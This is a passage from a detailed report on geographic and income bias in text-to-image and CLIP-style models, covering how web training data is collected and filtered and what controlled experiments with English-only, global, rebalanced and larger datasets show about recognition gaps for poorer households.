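A third option is to ask residents how they see their own country. Urman and colleagues set no standard of correctness because, they argue, setting one requires working with the communities in the pictures. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), participants tried to generate their ideal images of East Asian women. None got a satisfactory picture on the first attempt, and many found the makeup too Western. But a wealthy family in Lagos can't speak for a farming village, and residents may disagree with one another or prefer flattering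 pictures.

More local symbols wouldn't necessarily make pictures more faithful. *GeoDiv* also had Gemini rate how strongly pictures reflected local culture, from 1 (globalised) to 5 (deeply rooted in the culture). Its ratings correlated with residents' at only 0.41 on average. In the six countries where agreement was better, Gemini rated Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures as more rooted in local culture (3.28 on average) than GeoDE's real photographs of things around people (1.87).

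When a prompt names no country, there is no single correct distribution for the images to match. A developer could match the world's population, the user's location or the language of the prompt, and each would give different pictures. The income study has a similar problem because the link between skin tone and wealth varies by country. A reasonable minimum standard for income prompts is that changing "high income" to "low income" shouldn't change a person's skin tone.

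Where good data exist, actual conditions are probably the best standard for judging a large set of pictures, and residents should help decide which features matter. Auditors should state their standard before they see the results. FLUX.1's pictures of immaculate Nigerian houses match neither actual conditions in the country nor the full range of those conditions, though they might please some residents.

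## Finding out where training images come from and which ones filters remove

A training set may contain few pictures of Kenyan kitchens because the web has few with usable captions, or because a filter removed them. These causes need different remedies, so an auditor should examine the data before and after filtering.

### From a web page to a training set

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program searches these pages for images with alt text, a description that site owners attach for blind users and for times when an image fails to load. In a hypothetical case, it could find a photograph of a charcoal stove on a Kenyan shop's website. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes the next step, in which filters remove some of the images.

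If a shop posts a photo of a stove without alt text, the photo never enters the dataset. Among the million most popular websites, 22.1% of home-page images have no alt text, and site owners write many of the existing alt texts mainly to rank higher in search results. If the photo has alt text, a program downloads it, and other programs then remove duplicates, very small images and suspected pornography.

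Many datasets also keep only captions in a chosen language, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists as a typical step. An English-only check would reject the caption "jiko la mkaa", Swahili for a charcoal stove, and might reject a caption that is only a name. LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B, has 2.32 billion pairs with English captions and 2.26 billion in other languages, according to *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025). The remaining 1.27 billion, which LAION-2B leaves out, belong to no particular language, often because the caption just names a product or place.

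The last step is usually CLIP-filtering, which discards pairs that an existing CLIP model scores below a cut-off. LAION-2B's cut-off was 0.28, while DataComp's developers kept the top-scoring 30% of pairs. This step removed almost nine in ten of the about 50 billion pairs that LAION-5B started with. A newer filter did no better than CLIP scores in a small experiment in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025).

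The five "refrigerators" in the Michigan article show how this filtering could remove pictures of poor homes. If they were web pictures with that one-word caption, and the filter used the same version of CLIP, only the built-in appliance (0.29) would reach LAION-2B's cut-off. The filter would discard even the plain white fridge-freezer (0.26). Real captions are usually longer, which changes the scores. But if CLIP gives pictures of poor homes lower scores, the filter will tend to remove them from the next model's training data.

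### Locating pictures by their captions

Web pictures rarely come with a reliable location, and software that guesses the country from the picture alone does badly on indoor scenes. GeoCLIP, one such program, identified the right country for 55% of road pictures but only 20% of kitchen pictures. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred each picture's country from its caption.

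They studied 20 common things, from kitchens and cars to beaches and flags, in the English captions of three datasets: Re-LAION (a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual 12M, or CC12M. For each thing, they took up to a million captions per dataset that contained the word. One caption was "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". The method handles it in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, extracts the place name, "Ntinda".
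2. A program retrieves the ten closest matches from GeoNames, a gazetteer that lists places and their countries.
3. Gemini reads the caption again alongside these candidates and predicts the country, which here is Uganda.
4. A classifier checks that the picture shows a house, because a caption with the word "house" may accompany a picture of the people who live there.

Gemini's use of context matters because "Buffalo" can mean a city or an animal, and both Britain and the United States have a Cambridge. In a test on about 57,000 captions, each with a different place name, only 24% of the countries identified by simple text matching were correct, compared with 97% for the full method. The full method also found 91% of the countries it should have. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana and Yemen, so it doesn't seem to overlook such places.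 However, those sentences came from Wikipedia, and shop captions are messier.

The check for visible objects is weaker. Basu and colleagues trained its classifier on crowd-labelled pictures, about 600 per object including those kept for testing. It reached an F1 score of 0.88 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.69 for zero-shot CLIP. But it works from CLIP's embeddings, so it may wrongly reject kitchens from poor homes more often than those from richer ones. The team reduced this risk by choosing pictures from many regions and income groups. They also tested the classifier on countries absent from the training pictures, but these were China, Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and Spain, none of which is among the world's poorest.

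### Which countries the captions name

Across the three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48.0% of the located samples. Africa, home to nearly a fifth of the world's people, supplies 3.8%, and South America 1.8%. In each dataset, 15 countries account for more than 70% of located captions, and 12 of those countries are the same in all three. The 2017 analysis of ImageNet found a similar skew towards the United States in a much smaller, hand-labelled dataset.

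The shares for kitchens are more extreme. Of the kitchen pictures located from Re-LAION's English captions, 1.7% are from Africa and 0.2% from South America. The sample had 30,818 pictures of kitchens in the United States and 144 in Morocco. Gustafson and colleagues found CLIP's widest income and regional gaps mostly among things in kitchens and bathrooms, so the kitchen shares are more relevant to the recognition gap than the overall average.

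The language of the captions changes the balance considerably. Basu and colleagues translated captions in four other languages into English and located them in the same way. The table gives each continent's share of the located captions in Re-LAION:

| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 47.4% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
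| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Adding Spanish captions would clearly improve coverage of South America. But Africa stays below 4% in all five languages, so a dataset could become much more multilingual without showing much more of Africa. Captions in Arabic, French, Swahili or Hausa might change that, but the team didn't study them.

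### What the link with GDP means

In the English datasets, a country's share of the pictures correlates with its GDP at about 0.82. The United States has the largest economy and the most pictures, so it may contribute a lot to this figure. Among Re-LAION's pictures of houses, 61% are from Europe, and the correlation is only 0.28.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) is a useful check because it compares countries' ranks, so one huge country can't dominate the result. Across five image-text datasets, including DataComp-1B and COYO-700M, the average rank correlation with GDP was 0.778.

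However, they locate captions more crudely, by matching words against a list of 3,413 place names. In CC12M, this put Iceland first, with 10.2% of located captions. They suggest that repeated websites or clusters of similar content might be responsible. A simpler explanation may be that the list includes German country names and the matching ignores capital letters, so the English word "island" counts as Iceland, which is "Island" in German. Iceland doesn't affect the GDP correlation, which covers only countries with at least a million people, but other ambiguous words might. Some samples were also small. In RedCaps, a set of pictures from Reddit, only two captions pointed to each of Canada, China, Germany and India.

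GDP in these studies means the size of a whole economy, not income per person. GDP per person had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of pictures in Re-LAION. India has one of the world's largest economies but also many poor households, so the GDP result is evidence about which countries appear, but not much evidence about whether their pictures show rich or poor homes.

It also doesn't explain why large economies appear more often. They tend to have more people online, more web shops and more tourists with cameras. Internet use alone fits the data much less well than GDP. In Re-LAION, the number of internet users had a correlation of 0.34 with the number of pictures. In Nayeem and Rafiei's comparison, the percentage of people online explained 11% of the variation in countries' shares on average, against 61% for GDP. But someone who only reads messages on a phone counts as one internet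 user, the same as a shop owner with 10,000 captioned product photographs. A count of captioned pictures published in each country would be a better test, but neither study had one.

A fair share is also hard to define. Basu and colleagues compared geolocated pictures of eight things with outside statistics. For houses, they used the number of households in each country, and found that 47.5% of countries had less than two-thirds of the share of pictures that this number would predict. The number of households seems a sensible yardstick, but others are questionable. For cars they used vehicles per person, which ignores a country's size, and for mountains they used average elevation.

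### More pictures are not always more varied

To measure variety, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score. It starts from a table of the similarities between every two pictures of, say, roads in one country, calculated from CLIP embeddings. If $K$ is that table for $N$ pictures and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$, the score is

$$V=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

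The result is the effective number of different pictures. Two identical pictures score 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. A similarity of 0.6 between two pictures gives eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2 and a score of about 1.65.

Countries with more pictures in Re-LAION tended to have more varied ones, but the average rank correlation was 0.54. Norway had 715 road pictures and a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads through scenery. Many of the Mexican ones also show people and cars, and their captions often mention police or migrants. So some of Mexico's extra variety has little to do with roads and may not help a model recognise them. The score also depends on CLIP, which may miss differences between unfamiliar objects.

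Auditors should look at samples of the pictures as well as counts, because a thousand pictures of one country's luxury hotels would raise its total without showing how most people there live.

### Captions that name no place

All these shares exclude captions without a place name, which make up about 57% of the English captions on average. The proportion is highest for household things. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions, 85% of living-room captions and 88% of toilet captions lack a place name, compared with 13% of island captions and 17% of hotel captions.

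The missing captions could change the result a great deal. If a fraction $c$ of captions name a place, and a country has a share $s$ of those, its share $S$ of all the pictures must satisfy

$$cs\;\le\;S\;\le\;cs+(1-c)$$

With $c$ = 0.43 and $s$ = 0.48, the combined share of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the unlocated pictures come from those countries, to 78%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the captions alone can't narrow the range.

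The direction of the error is also uncertain. An American shop selling worktops to Americans has little reason to mention the United States, but a travel blogger in Morocco would probably mention Morocco. If such captions are typical, 48% would understate the real imbalance. An auditor could compare the web addresses of located and unlocated captions. If addresses ending in .ke or .br were equally common in both groups, the located captions would be a more believable sample.

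A place name can also mislead. The caption "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" would count towards the United States wherever the photographer was standing.

### What CLIP-filtering removes

Hong and colleagues studied the filter using the 12.8 million image-text pairs in the small version of CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp. They scored every pair with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million, as DataComp's developers had done. Then they calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

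A program identified the language of 100,000 captions. English made up 35.5% of them and had a pass rate of 0.48, the highest of any language. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next. Generally, the rarer a language was in the raw data, the lower its pass rate.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification: a group that is already under-represented in the raw data loses a larger share of its pairs to the filter. If group $g$ has a share $q_g$ of the raw data and a pass rate $p_g$, and the overall pass rate is $p$, its share afterwards is

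$$q'_g=\frac{q_g\,p_g}{p}$$

For English, this gives 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30, or about 57%. The table adds an invented rare language that makes up 2% of the raw captions:

| Captions | Share before | Pass rate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.5% | 48% | 57% |
| Everything else | 64.5% | 20% | 43% |
| The invented language (part of "everything else") | 2% | 15% | 1% |

The 20% is derived from the other numbers, not published. There are about 18 English captions for each one in the rare language before filtering, and 57 afterwards. Hong and colleagues measured the same effect for gender in pictures with a single face. A face-recognition service labelled 42% more of these pictures male than female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards.

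Web addresses showed a similar regional pattern. Among country domains (endings such as .jp) with at least 10,000 pairs, those with the highest pass rates were mainly Western and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. Sorting websites by the country of their server gave much the same result, although a site's server may well be outside its owner's country. American and British news sites also had much higher pass rates than news sites from other countries.

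Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rates, and rates for online shops were also high. This could affect both where the objects in the training data come from and how they look. A shop's picture of a stove usually shows a new, clean product in good light, and a stove in a poor home seldom looks like that.

### How much of the difference is language

OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so it may give a Thai caption a low score even when the caption is accurate. To check this, Hong and colleagues repeated the regional comparisons with English captions only. The differences shrank, and some non-Western regions now had high pass rates, though many still had low ones.

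That implies that language causes much of the regional difference. A filter that handles more languages, or a separate cut-off for each language, might recover many non-Western pictures without collecting new data. The rest of the difference may arise because CLIP recognises these pictures less well, or because alt text on websites in some countries is less accurate.

The finished dataset still lacks the Thai pictures that the filter removed, whatever the reason, so the smaller gap among English captions shouldn't reassure anyone judging the dataset. Pictures with English captions may also show an unrepresentative side of Thailand, since hotels and exporters have more reason to write in English than families do.

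Hong and colleagues don't claim that a picture's origin causes the filter to reject it. The filter is meant to remove bad captions, so it should reject more from a country whose websites have worse ones. An auditor could test whether caption quality explains the rejections by asking Thai speakers whether a sample of kept and discarded captions correctly describe their pictures. If accurate Thai captions are rejected more often than accurate British ones, the filter is at fault.

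### From skewed data to a model's mistakes

Even a perfect count of training images from each country wouldn't prove that the imbalance causes the recognition gap, because bad test labels and hard images could also contribute.

In a study of gender bias, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in the dataset by apparent gender. For each of 2,261 jobs and social roles, they calculated how often women appeared in pictures whose captions used the word, and compared this with how strongly CLIP models trained on the dataset linked the word to women. For one model, a linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in its bias, depending on the test pictures.

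This is still a correlation, but it links particular imbalances in the data to particular biases in the model. The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. A test for poor households could also have too few examples.

An auditor could do something similar for recognition by counting the pictures of each object with a known location in each region, then checking whether accuracy on GeoDE is lowest where the counts are lowest. Comparing the same object across regions would make the result more convincing, since stoves may be harder to recognize than chairs in every region.

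A model's output can also be narrower than its training data. Basu and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION-2B, using prompts that named a thing and a country. The training pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. The generated Indian cars looked old and dilapidated, although the training pictures of Indian cars varied widely. The short prompts may explain some of this difference, because captions often give more detail. But a count of training pictures wouldn't have predicted the dilapidated cars. Training otherwise identical models with and without a filter tests more directly how the data affects the output.

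### What developers disclose

These audits cover public datasets released between 2021 and 2024, and even the newest, Re-LAION, is a revision of one from 2022. Researchers still use these datasets, but they may differ greatly from the data behind current commercial models. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* noted in 2026 that OpenAI had never released CLIP's training data. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many companies don't release their collection methods, let alone their filters. Basu and colleagues say it is unclear how far their findings apply to closed datasets such as DALL-E's.

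The documentation of public datasets has gaps too. Google hasn't explained how it crawled the web for CC12M. Nayeem and Rafiei checked the documentation of 16 datasets and benchmarks, 11 of them text-only. All 16 had documented sources, but only five provided details that an outsider could use to trace the content, such as web addresses or language tags.

Auditors may also be unable to obtain the exact data an older model was trained on. LAION distributes links instead of images, and the copy of LAION-400M that Girrbach and colleagues downloaded in September 2022 contained 90.7% of the original dataset. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it.

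A developer who won't release a dataset could still publish totals. The most useful totals would be the number of image-text pairs in each language and from each country domain before and after every filter, along with the scoring model and cut-off used. An auditor could then calculate pass rates and exclusion amplification without seeing the images.

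## Changing the training data: what controlled experiments show

To test whether skewed training data causes a model's mistakes, researchers train models that differ only in their data. They use the same architecture, train each model on the same number of image-text pairs and test all the models on the same pictures. Bad labels and dim photographs in the test set then affect every model alike, so if accuracy differs by more than it does between repeated training runs on the same data, the training data must be the cause.

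The experiment also tests a remedy, because the difference in accuracy is what a developer would gain or lose by switching datasets.

A small difference doesn't rule out the training data as the cause, though. Most of these experiments change the languages of the captions, which may not add pictures of poor homes. A web picture with a Swahili caption may show a hotel lobby, for example. If the income gap barely changes, the cause could still be that every version of the data has too few pictures of poor homes.

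### English-only data against global data

Pouget and colleagues made three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of captioned web images. The English-only version kept only images with English captions, as the developers of CLIP and SigLIP had done. The global version kept captions in every language. The translated version had the same images as the global one, but with all captions machine-translated into English. The team trained three small SigLIP models on each version, from different random starting points, and showed each model 10 billion image-caption pairs.

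| Test | English-only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GLDv2 landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding a caption's picture | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

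COCO is a standard set of captioned photographs. Like ImageNet, it is a Western-oriented benchmark, meaning its pictures come mostly from North America and Europe. Compared with English-only data, translated global data significantly raised scores on the four worldwide tests and significantly lowered them on the three Western-oriented ones. Some loss is unsurprising, because the total was fixed at 10 billion pairs, so every added Thai or Spanish pair replaced an English one.

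Without translation, global data raised Dollar Street accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The test labels are in English, so a model that learned about a pot from a Thai caption may not connect the object with the English word. More varied images seem to improve object naming only if the model can link them to the test language.

The benefit was largest for poorer homes. English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with incomes up to $200 a month and 62.4% in those above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points:

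$$\frac{32.5-27.4}{32.5}\approx0.16$$

Dropping the English-only filter and translating the captions thus removed about a sixth of the income gap, and five-sixths remained.

The gap probably narrowed partly because scores fell for rich homes. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. If the gain shrank in equal steps from the poorest to the richest of the four income groups, the poorest group gained about 4 points and the richest lost about 1. The regional results fit this estimate, since accuracy rose for South America and Africa but fell for North America and Europe. On MaRVL, results improved for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts and stayed about the same for the Tamil and Swahili ones.

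Better training data couldn't close all of the remaining gap, because some of it comes from using ImageNet's categories as labels, which adds errors on pictures of poor homes. Repeating the experiment with Dollar Street's own topic names would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

### Telling places apart

The geo-localisation probe, which predicts from an image's embedding where the picture was taken, showed much larger differences. The table gives its accuracy after training on ten pictures from each place:

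| Pictures and target | English-only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, country | 17.5% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| XM3600, country | 18.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| GeoDE, country | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| GeoDE, region | 32.0% | 40.5% | 41.1% |

With 25 pictures per place, the advantage of translated global data on GeoDE's countries grew from 10 points to 13. The probe doesn't use the text encoder, so translation made little difference here. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the global images themselves that it did not learn from English-captioned images.

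Training on translated global data improved the model's ability to predict a picture's country more than its ability to name the objects in it. On Dollar Street, country prediction improved by 3 points and object naming by 1.4, although country prediction started from a much lower level. On GeoDE, country prediction improved by almost 10 points and object naming by 1. A developer who reported only the country predictions would overstate how much better the model recognises objects.

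### Global training followed by English

Pouget and colleagues also looked for a way to keep the benefits of global data without losing accuracy on ImageNet. They trained models on one version of the data and switched to another partway through, or mixed the two versions from the start. All the models in this table had the same total amount of training, and "global" means the translated version:

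| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English-only throughout | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global throughout | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global, then English-only for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English-only, then global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| English-only, then global for the last third | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English-only to one part global | 46.4% | 70.3% |
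| Mixed throughout, equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Finishing training on English data restored the ImageNet score almost completely, but kept only 2.1 of the 5.7 points that global data had added on landmarks. Mixing the data at five to one did about as well on both tests. An equal mix kept most of the landmark gain and lowered the ImageNet score by less than a point, so it looks like the better choice for a model meant for worldwide use.

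A developer who already has a globally trained model may need only 50,000 further training steps to tune it, while training a new model on mixed data takes about 610,000.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that models trained on English first remain behind on culturally diverse tests even after tuning on global data, but their results on landmark recognition support this only for short tuning. A model that switched to global data for the last sixth of training scored 46.2%. One that switched for the last third scored 49.2%, about the same as a model trained on global data throughout. The order seems to matter less than how much global data the model sees near the end.

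These comparisons cover landmarks and ImageNet but not household income, so they don't show whether the narrower income gap would persist after a final stage of English-only training.

### Ten times as much data

If a web collection contains few pictures of an unusual object, a larger collection should contain more. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this by training models on 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages, with no quality filter, and on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion of those pairs. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so a model with the smallest sample was trained on each pair about 100 times.

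They trained SigLIP models in three sizes: ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, whose image encoders have about 86, 300 and 600 million parameters. The table shows accuracy with 10 billion and then 100 billion different pairs:

| Test | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, geo-localisation probe | 24.2% → 27.9% | 35.9% → 41.7% | 40.9% → 46.3% |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.1% → 48.4% | 51.9% → 51.0% | 51.4% → 52.6% |
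| GLDv2 landmarks | 39.0% → 40.6% | 53.6% → 54.3% | 59.9% → 61.2% |
| ImageNet | 60.6% → 61.0% | 70.3% → 71.5% | 74.4% → 75.1% |

The researchers conclude that more data helps on tests of cultural diversity but does little on Western-oriented ones. The improvement across the cultural tests was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.002), but half of those tests were geo-localisation probes, which account for most of the gain. On Dollar Street, the probe improved by an average of 5 points and object naming by 0.2. Accuracy on ImageNet, a Western-oriented test, rose by about 0.7 points.

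The researchers also claim that more data reduces disparity, meaning the largest difference in accuracy between groups. Their own results by income support this only for the smallest model:

| Model | Different pairs | Poorest group | Richest group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1 billion | 29.4% | 62.0% | 32.5 |
| ViT-B | 100 billion | 32.0% | 61.0% | 29.0 |
| ViT-L | 1 billion | 33.7% | 63.4% | 29.7 |
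| ViT-L | 100 billion | 33.7% | 64.1% | 30.4 |
| ViT-H | 1 billion | 32.3% | 64.5% | 32.2 |
| ViT-H | 100 billion | 34.1% | 66.1% | 32.1 |

Training on a hundred times as many different pairs narrowed the gap by 3.5 points in ViT-B, widened it by 0.7 in ViT-L and left it almost unchanged in ViT-H. Chance could explain the changes in the two larger models, and perhaps the one in ViT-B too. The published error rates are consistent with groups of 1,077 test pictures each. Even if those pictures were independent, a single gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Testing two models on the same pictures removes some of that uncertainty, but there seems to have been only one run of each model.

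The claim has better support across GeoDE's regions, where the largest gap narrowed in all three model sizes. But in ViT-B, the gap narrowed from 4.7 to 4.4 points while accuracy fell slightly for both Africa and Europe.

Larger models didn't close the income gap either. When models were trained on 100 billion different image-text pairs, moving from ViT-B to ViT-H added 2 points of accuracy for the poorest group and 5 for the richest. The poorest group's accuracy stayed just over half the richest group's, similar to the pattern Mahbub and Biswas found in ImageNet classifiers.

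The extra data also had little effect on gender bias. ViT-H matched random ImageNet pictures with "male" rather than "female" 85% of the time with 10 billion pairs and 87% with 100 billion. The researchers also built PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, on top of their ViT-L encoders. With the encoder frozen, its average score was 75.1 with 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. The tests were mostly standard ones, so they don't show how well PaliGemma handles pictures of poor homes.

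### What quality filters cost

The same researchers tested quality filters by training ViT-L models on three sets of 5 billion pairs. One was a random sample of English pairs. CLIP-filtering produced another set of English pairs. A classifier that the team had trained on web data to recognise matching pairs selected the last one. The table shows accuracy after each model had seen 30 billion examples:

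| Test | Random English | CLIP-filtered | Selected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Poorest income group | 33.0% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Richest income group | 65.7% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| Dollar Street, geo-localisation probe | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| GLDv2 landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |

Both filters badly damaged the model's ability to tell countries apart, but on household objects CLIP-filtering lowered accuracy by 2 points, while the classifier raised it by more than 2. The researchers' conclusion that filters hurt cultural diversity is therefore too broad for household objects. The earlier figure for CLIP-filtering, a rise in Dollar Street error from 61.0% to 67.1%, averages object recognition with the geo-localisation probe, and the probe accounts for about five-sixths of the rise.

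The income gap alone is a misleading measure of this experiment's results. CLIP-filtering narrowed the gap from 32.7 points to 30.1, but only because accuracy fell more for the richest group (3.4 points) than for the poorest (0.8 points). The classifier widened the gap to 33.9 points while slightly improving accuracy for both groups.

### Giving rare languages more weight

Another option is to keep all the data but show the model some languages more often. Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8% of the 100 billion pairs. The researchers raised each language to 1% of the training examples and sampled the other 93% from the original data.

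This helped the model match pictures with captions in those languages. ViT-L's accuracy at finding a picture's Swahili caption rose from 21% to 34%. Average retrieval accuracy across the seven languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, while accuracy in other languages fell by only about 0.3 points.

Repeating scarce data has limits, however. Māori captions made up about 0.001% of the original pairs, so raising their share to 1% meant repeating each one roughly a thousand times. The model still found the right picture for a Māori caption less than 4% of the time.

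Rebalancing did not reliably improve accuracy on household objects. The team tried it on all three amounts of data, and overall Dollar Street accuracy fell each time, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Accuracy for the poorest group fell by 1.0 points with 1 billion different pairs and 1.5 with 10 billion, but rose by 0.9 with 100 billion. In that last case the income gap narrowed from 30.4 points to 27.8, mostly because accuracy fell for the richest group.

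These results suggest that choosing training data by language is not a good way to represent poor households. Hebrew captions come largely from a rich country, and images with Hindi captions don't necessarily show the homes of poor Hindi speakers.

### Choosing data language by language

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to select worldwide data without using an existing CLIP model to filter it. The Meta-led team extended the method OpenAI used for CLIP, which relies on a list of search terms and limits the number of image-text pairs per term.

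For MetaCLIP 2, they made a separate list of concepts for each language. The entries came from Wikipedia in 329 languages and from versions of WordNet in 31 languages. A program identifies each caption's language and looks for words from that language's list. If concept $c$ matches $n_c$ captions in language $\ell$, each match gives its pair this chance of entering the training set:

$$P(\text{keep})=\min\left(1,\frac{t_\ell}{n_c}\right)$$

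where $t_\ell$ is the language's threshold. The program keeps every pair that contains a rare concept and only a sample of the pairs that contain common ones. With a threshold of 170,000, which Meta used for an earlier English dataset, a word found in 17 million captions would give each of them a 1% chance.

That threshold would be far too high for a small language. If its word for "kitchen" appeared in 100,000 captions, the program would keep them all, and common things would crowd out rare ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore choose each threshold so that rare concepts supply the same share $p$ of matches in every language:

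$$\frac{\sum_{c:\,n_c<t_\ell}n_c}{\sum_c n_c}=p$$

For English, $p$ is about 6%. In a trial with a small model, using the English threshold for every language gave an ImageNet accuracy of 61.1%. Using a separate threshold for each language raised it to 64.7%, still below the 67.5% of an English-only model.

Researchers call this loss the "curse of multilinguality". Chuang and colleagues argue that it comes from training too small a model on too few examples. English captions made up about 44% of their worldwide data, so they increased the number of pairs seen by a factor of 2.3. The model then saw as many English pairs as an English-only model, with the other languages on top:

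$$0.44\times29\text{ billion}\approx13\text{ billion}$$

The table shows the results. The Dollar Street column counts only a model's first answer.

| Model | Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street | Landmarks | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | – | – | – |
| ViT-L | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% | – | – | – |
| ViT-H | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% |
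| ViT-H | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% |
| ViT-H | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% |

At ViT-L size, the worldwide model scored lower on ImageNet than the English-only model, even though it saw as many English pairs. The larger ViT-H worldwide model scored higher than its English-only equivalent, but only with longer training. When it saw just 13 billion worldwide pairs, it scored 0.9 points lower.

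*No Filter* tested replacing English data with global data, whereas Chuang and colleagues mostly tested adding global data to English data, with more than twice the amount of training. They had no English-only model that processed 29 billion pairs, so their results can't show whether the same amount of extra training on English data would have raised ImageNet accuracy just as much.

The comparison of two ViT-H models that each saw 13 billion pairs is a fairer test of the data. Worldwide data raised landmark accuracy by 13 points and GeoDE accuracy by about 1, but didn't change Dollar Street accuracy. Top-five accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 63.3% to 63.7%. Chuang and colleagues describe the improvement on these datasets as significant, which is right for landmarks but not for household objects. They don't break Dollar Street down by income, so accuracy could have risen for the poorest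 homes and fallen for richer ones.

### SigLIP 2's mostly English mixture

Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of SigLIP 2's training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, to balance its scores on English and multilingual tests. SigLIP 2 scored higher on ImageNet than mSigLIP, an older multilingual SigLIP of the same size (83.4% versus 80.8%), but it was less accurate at finding captions in XM3600's 36 languages (57.5% versus 62.8%).

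Chuang and colleagues criticise this as putting English first, but in their own tests SigLIP 2 scores slightly higher than mSigLIP on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks. An encoder can evidently become worse at languages and still recognise pictures from around the world just as well.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the 90% share, because Tschannen and colleagues also changed the training method, for example by having the model write captions. Comparisons between different developers' pipelines are just as hard to interpret. On landmarks, SigLIP 2 scored 48.5% and Meta's English-only model 52.8%, so the share of English can't explain why the worldwide MetaCLIP 2 did so much better than SigLIP 2.

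Chuang and colleagues also report 36.7% for SigLIP 2 on Dollar Street, while Tschannen and colleagues report 55.2% for one version of the model. The results probably differ because the two teams used different lists of labels.

### Filtering for scores or keeping global data

Filtering helps most when training is short. Many web captions don't describe their pictures, and a short run has few examples to waste on them. In the Google DeepMind experiment, CLIP-filtering raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points after 1 billion examples, but by only 0.4 after 30 billion. Its effect on household objects went from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. A filter that looks harmless in a short trial may therefore reduce performance in a full training run.

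Pouget and colleagues call on developers to stop training on data filtered to English, whether directly or through a model that favours English captions. Chuang and colleagues add that when developers use CLIP as a filter, CLIP determines which data they keep, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the data CLIP itself was trained on.

Some filtering is compatible with global data, though. Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison after a filter trained on global data had removed about 60% of the pairs. Translated global data still beat English-only data by 2.2 points on Dollar Street, and its disadvantage on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points. They trained only one model of each kind this time, so the exact figures are less reliable.

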